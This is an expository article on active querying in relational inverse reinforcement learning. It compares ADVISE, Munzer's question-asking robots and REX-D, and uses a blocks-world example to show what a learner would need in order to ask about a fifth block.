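Manuel Lopes co-wrote both the paper that introduced active queries to inverse reinforcement learning and the paper by Munzer and colleagues that introduced RCSI. The two ideas complement each other, because a lifted reward applies to worlds where the expert has never acted, and a query can check whether the reward is correct in those worlds. Inria's report on the project behind RCSI named active requests for information as a later step. Around that time and in the following years, researchers built several relational systems that ask a teacher for help, but most learn a policy or the dynamics instead of a reward.

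### A question that needs a fifth block

The ambiguity in RCSI's unstack task shows how a query could help. As a hypothetical example, suppose that after demonstrations with four blocks, the learner assigns equal probability to two rewards. The counting rule gives a reward of 1 when exactly four blocks are clear, while the relational rule gives 1 when no block lies on another.

In a four-block world, the two rewards are equal in all 73 states. They have the same Q-function and predict the same actions, so an answer in any state gives no information about which rule is right. Policy entropy is also 0 in every state, so a learner that used it would have no questions to ask. A learner that used action entropy would keep asking questions that reveal nothing about the two rules, as in the jail.

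Now add a fifth block, and let a lie on b while c, d and e stand on the floor. Four blocks are clear, so an expert who follows the counting rule has reached the goal. This expert will wait, or might move a onto another block, which keeps four blocks clear. An expert who follows the relational rule will put a on the floor. If the expert never errs, the answer is worth 1 bit and settles the question. If the expert follows the true reward 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time, the expected information gain is

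$$1 + 0.9\log_2 0.9 + 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.53 \text{ bits}$$

One answer then raises the probability of the rule it supports to 90%, and a second matching answer raises it to about 99%.

For a noisily rational expert with a discount factor of 0.9, the same question gives about 0.85 bits of information at $\eta = 5$ but only 0.05 bits at $\eta = 1$. Fourteen actions are available in this state, and at $\eta = 1$ even an expert who wants every block on the floor puts block a there only 24% of the time.

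After adding a block, the learner still has to ask about an informative state. A perfect expert's next action distinguishes the two rules in only 21 of the 501 five-block states, namely the 20 with one block on another and the rest on the floor, and the one with every block on the floor. In the other 480, both rules make it optimal to take a block off a tower and put it on the floor. A learner that drew five-block states uniformly at random would need about 24 queries on average to find an informative one.

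With whole demonstrations, any five-block starting state distinguishes the two rules, because an expert who follows the counting rule always ends up with four clear blocks and one who follows the relational rule ends up with five. A three-block world would also help, though less. Four clear blocks are impossible there, so an expert who follows the counting rule would act at random. In the three-block state where a sits on b and c lies on the floor, an otherwise perfect expert's answer provides 0.55 bits of information.

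### Advice about groups of states

*Active Advice Seeking for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Odom and Natarajan, 2016) presents ADVISE, an algorithm that learns a reward and lets the learner ask about many states at once. The expert answers with a set of preferred actions and a set of actions to avoid, and may leave some actions out. For example, the learner might ask what to do at any yellow light. The expert could prefer braking and advise against accelerating, but not mention steering, because some drivers will be about to turn right.

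ADVISE extends Ng and Russell's linear program. For each state $s$ that the advice covers, with preferred actions $\mathrm{Pr}$ and avoided actions $\mathrm{Av}$, it adds the condition

$$\min_{a \in \mathrm{Pr}} Q^{\pi}(s,a) \;\geq\; \max_{a' \in \mathrm{Av}} Q^{\pi}(s,a')$$

Every preferred action must be at least as good as every avoided one. The program allows a demonstrated action to be worse than an alternative but penalizes this, so advice can override a bad demonstration.

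The learner chooses its questions as follows:

1. Group the states in which the demonstrator chose actions in similar proportions.
2. Learn a reward from the demonstrations and any advice received so far.
3. Score each state by a weighted average of two entropies, one for the demonstrated actions and one for the noisily rational policy under the current reward.
4. Ask about the group with the highest average score, add the answer and return to step 2.

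The grouping relies on people making the same mistake in similar situations. A driver who rolls through one stop sign probably rolls through others, so one piece of advice can correct the habit.

Odom and Natarajan tested ADVISE on a grid with obstacles, a sailing problem, and a traffic-light control problem with two intersections and 256 states. The demonstrator made systematic mistakes in certain states, and the adviser was always right. In all three problems, advice about groups of states improved performance after fewer questions than advice about single states, while advice about random states did not improve it comparably. However, the comparison counted only the number of questions, and a question about a group may take more thought to answer.

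On the grid and in the sailing problem, over 90% of the states were in a group whose most common optimal action suited them. For the traffic lights, it was 70%. Performance fell when the researchers deliberately moved states into the wrong groups. They also tried ADVISE on a real drone that had to visit waypoints in order. The demonstrations were wrong 40% of the time, and advice made the drone's flights more reliable.

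The form of the answers would suit the blocks world. When three blocks lie on the floor and the task is to stack them, the expert can mark all six opening moves as preferred in one answer, and waiting as an action to avoid.

The scores are less suitable because ADVISE keeps only one reward at a time, so the entropy of its policy has the same weakness as action entropy. If the linear program had returned the counting rule, the score could not have been used to detect that the relational rule also fitted the demonstrations. The groups are also lists of individual states, so none could include a five-block state before the learner had one. Odom and Natarajan suggest that relational techniques would make the advice more expressive and capture the structure that their groups only approximate.

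They pursued this suggestion in a second paper from the same year, listed with other work from Natarajan's group in StARLinG Lab's *Closing the loop*. The paper is about probabilistic logic models, which predict facts about objects, such as whether a professor advises a student. The learner first trains boosted relational trees on noisy examples and computes the entropy of each prediction. It then trains more relational trees to predict those entropies. A path through one of these trees is a conjunction of conditions that describes examples with similar uncertainty, and the learner uses it as a question for the expert. It might ask which relation the expert would expect between a professor and a student who have written a paper together.

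This method learns a classifier. In one of its five test domains, a five-lane highway, the labels were driving actions, so the classifier was a policy. The learner's best question there was what to do when a car is in the left lane. Randomly generated questions were often useless. One example was what to do with cars on the left, on the right and in front, a situation that rarely occurred and had no obvious answer. Uncertainty helped the learner find the useful conditions. But the two researchers answered the questions themselves, so the tests don't show whether someone without their experience would have understood them.

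### Robots that ask before acting

Munzer and colleagues used questions to teach a robot its part in a joint task. The robot learns a lifted policy with TBRIL while it works. Before each step it predicts the next activity, which may be its own or the human's. The robot acts if the activity is its own and it is confident in the prediction. If it isn't confident, it asks whether the prediction is right.

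To estimate its confidence, the robot trains 50 models, each on a random 40% of the decisions recorded so far. Let $q_n$ be the list of scores that model $n$ gives to the available decisions, and let $\mathcal{Q}_p$ be all the lists of scores under which every decision in a proposed set $p$ would be optimal. The risk of the proposal is

$$r_p = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{n=1}^{50}\, \min_{q \in \mathcal{Q}_p} \lVert q - q_n \rVert$$

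A proposal's risk is the average change in the models' scores that would make it optimal. Suppose 40 models score two decisions at 1 and 0.4, and another 10 score them at 0.4 and 1. If the robot proposes the first decision, the scores from the 40 models don't need to change because they already rank it higher. Both scores from each of the other 10 would have to move to 0.7, a distance of 0.42, so the proposal's risk is 0.085. The robot picks the proposal with the lowest risk, and if that risk is above a threshold, it asks a question.

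In the simulated toolbox task, Munzer and colleagues compared this robot with one that learned from ten complete demonstrations and then stopped asking. Over 20 assemblies, the robot that could keep asking needed 56 explicit instructions instead of 115 but made 0.3 more errors. In the five-block world, however many demonstrations the other robot received, the robot that could keep asking had a threshold at which it needed fewer instructions and made fewer errors. With a real Baxter robot, the user had to change 22 suggestions in the first assembly, 6 in the second and 4 in the third. The robot made no errors because the researchers had set a low threshold.

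The risk estimate worked better in the blocks world, where wrong decisions clearly tended to have a higher risk than right ones. In the toolbox task, the risks of right and wrong decisions overlapped more, so the robot still made some mistakes at low thresholds. The size of the classifier's scores also depends partly on how it was trained, so a threshold that works for one task may not work for another. The robot also assigns a risk of 0 to any decision on record for exactly the same state, so one wrong instruction can lead it to repeat a mistake that it rates as having no risk.

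Munzer and colleagues used similar questions to learn the user's preferences in the 2017 study where they gave the robot the task's reward. In simulation, asking before every action reduced the feedback needed in the toolbox task from the start, because a mistake there led to states where further mistakes were possible. In the blocks world, it required more feedback at first but less later. The real robot asked only when its potential error, estimated using 25 models each trained on 75% of the data, was high. The user's corrections fell from 19 in the first assembly to 5 in the fourth, even though the fourth began from a new state.

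Munzer's doctoral thesis, *Représentations relationnelles et apprentissage interactif pour l'apprentissage efficace du comportement coopératif* (2017), combines relational inverse reinforcement learning with this kind of interactive training. It reports learning a team's behaviour both as a policy and as a reward. However, the robot's questions depend on its confidence about the next activity, not about the reward. The robot also asks only in states the team has reached, so one that works with four blocks will never ask about five, however uncertain its models would be there.

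### Asking when no plan works

In *Relational Reinforcement Learning with Guided Demonstrations*, Martínez, Alenyà and Torras treat the opposite problem, in which the robot has the reward but not the dynamics, and starts without a list of possible actions. Their algorithm, REX-D, learns lifted rules that state when an action works and what effects it may have, with a probability for each effect.

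REX-D treats a state as known when the rules for all the actions learned so far have enough recorded examples (two in the experiments). The count is relational, so picking up one box also counts as experience with other boxes in the same situation. In an unknown state, the robot tries the action with the fewest examples. In a known state, it follows a plan if it can find one and otherwise asks the teacher to demonstrate the best action.

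Demonstrations save so much exploration because a robot learns more from a successful action than from a failed one. All the preconditions of a successful action must have held in that state, but when an action with several preconditions fails, the robot can't tell which of them was missing. If an action might require any of 16 atoms to be true or false, a robot exploring alone would, in the worst case, try all $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ combinations before its first success. Starting from one successful demonstration, it can find the preconditions with 16 tests by changing one atom at a time.

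The teacher also needs to know which action the robot is missing, so REX-D looks for an "excuse", a small change to the current state that would make the task solvable. In an assembly task, for example, the planner might succeed if the pendulum were already in place. The robot then reports that it hasn't learned to place the pendulum, and the teacher can demonstrate that action instead of one the robot has already learned.

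Martínez and colleagues tested REX-D on a blocks world in which putting a block down may destroy whatever is beneath it. REX-D asked for five to seven demonstrations, none after the fifth episode, and needed about 120 fewer exploratory actions than an earlier algorithm without demonstrations. In the assembly task, the researchers replaced one part with a new version. If the robot first completed the steps it had already learned, it needed only one more demonstration; otherwise, the teacher had to carry out the whole assembly. The teacher in these tests was a program with the correct rules.

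Rules like these could predict the effects of actions in worlds of other sizes, which a relational reward learner needs for planning. But a robot that asked for the same reason as REX-D would not ask about the ambiguity in the unstack task. Moving a fifth block follows the same rules as moving the other four, so if the robot had adopted the counting rule, it could still find a plan, and it would stop with one block still on another.

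### What a full method would need

The table compares what each system learns and asks, and whether it could have raised the five-block question after training on four blocks.

| System | What it learns | What it asks for | Could it raise the five-block question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odom and Natarajan, ADVISE | A reward | Preferred and avoided actions in a group of states | No, it groups only the states it already has |
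| Relational advice-seeking | A classifier, which can be a policy | Preferred and avoided labels under a logical condition | No, it looks for uncertainty in its training examples |
| Munzer and colleagues, joint tasks | A lifted policy | Approval or correction of the next activity | Only if it reached such a state and its models disagreed |
| Munzer and colleagues, preferences | An addition to a known Q-function | Approval or correction of the next activity | No, it already has the task's reward |
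| Martínez and colleagues | Lifted dynamics | A demonstration of an action | No, it already has the reward |

None of these systems learns a lifted reward by choosing its own questions across worlds of different sizes. They are only a few examples from robotics, planning and relational learning, so such a method may exist. Work on related problems continued with a 2018 paper by Das and colleagues on actively eliciting preferences for planning, which StARLinG Lab lists, and Silva's 2021 master's thesis on combining advice and reward learning, *Active Advice Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*.

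A learner must keep both rewards before it can find the five-block question. RCSI can't do this because it returns a single reward tree. When two tests fit the data equally well, TILDE picks one and discards the other. The classifier's ten boosted trees can't serve as separate hypotheses about the task, because only their sum is meaningful. The classifier's probabilities don't help either, since they describe how likely the expert is to choose an action, not how likely a reward is to be correct.

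An ensemble is the smallest change that might work. The learner could run RCSI on 50 different samples of the data to get 50 reward trees, much as the robot trained 50 policies. In the original experiments, repeated runs on fresh four-block data produced both the count and the relational rule, so an ensemble might well contain both. But it might not if all the samples come from the same demonstrations. If TILDE always breaks the tie the same way, all 50 trees will contain the same rule, even though the data support the other equally well. Choosing at random between equally good tests would help, but the share of trees with a given rule would still not be its posterior probability.

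Bayesian goal inference would assign probabilities to a list of candidate rules, which the learner could build by combining predicates up to a certain length. The difficulty would then be choosing the prior. The counting rule and the relational rule predict four-block behaviour equally well, so observing that behaviour doesn't change their relative probabilities. If the prior favours the relational rule at 95% to 5%, even a perfect answer to the five-block question would provide only 0.29 bits of information on average, and the learner may choose a different question.

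A list of rules can also omit the right one. Suppose the expert wants at least four clear blocks. In the five-block state with a on b, this expert waits, and the learner concludes that the counting rule is correct. When the learner later finds all five blocks on the floor, it will stack one on another, although the expert would have been satisfied with the blocks as they were. A question about that state would expose the error, but the learner has no reason to ask it once the counting rule is the only candidate left.

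The learner also needs to search through worlds of different sizes. The methods for choosing an environment keep the set of states fixed, so they can't add a block, and scoring every state would be impossible in large worlds. Lifted rewards make the search much easier. Neither of the two rules depends on which block is which, so the learner needs to examine only one state for each arrangement of tower heights. There are 176 such arrangements for fifteen blocks, and 29 in total for all worlds with up to six. The number of cases grows if a candidate rule refers to colours or to a particular block.

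The learner could start with the smallest worlds and stop at the first state where the answer would be informative enough. To compute the expected answers, it has to plan for every candidate reward in every world it considers. This is easy with five blocks, and small scenes are also easier for a person to judge. But some pairs of rules differ only in large worlds. If the training data had come from ten-block worlds, the two rules would have been "ten clear blocks" and "no block on a block", and the closest equivalent to the question above would need eleven blocks.

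Finally, the learner has to ask questions a person can answer. It could show a picture of the five blocks and ask for the next move, or ask for a complete demonstration if someone can supply another block. It could also ask the person to compare a finished scene with four clear blocks to one with five. Any of these questions would distinguish between the rules if the person never erred, and the comparison doesn't require the person to plan.

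A general question would cover more cases. The learner might ask whether the task is finished when four blocks are clear but one block still lies on another. The answer would apply to any number of blocks, as relational advice does, and nobody would have to set up a scene. But people may answer general questions with a typical case in mind. In the tests of relational advice, one randomly generated question was whether a professor advises a student. A person could easily answer yes, but most professors don't advise most students, so a model that applied the answer to every pair would make many false predictions. To guard against this, the learner could follow a general answer with one or two concrete scenes in which the rule, taken literally, has a consequence the person might not have intended.
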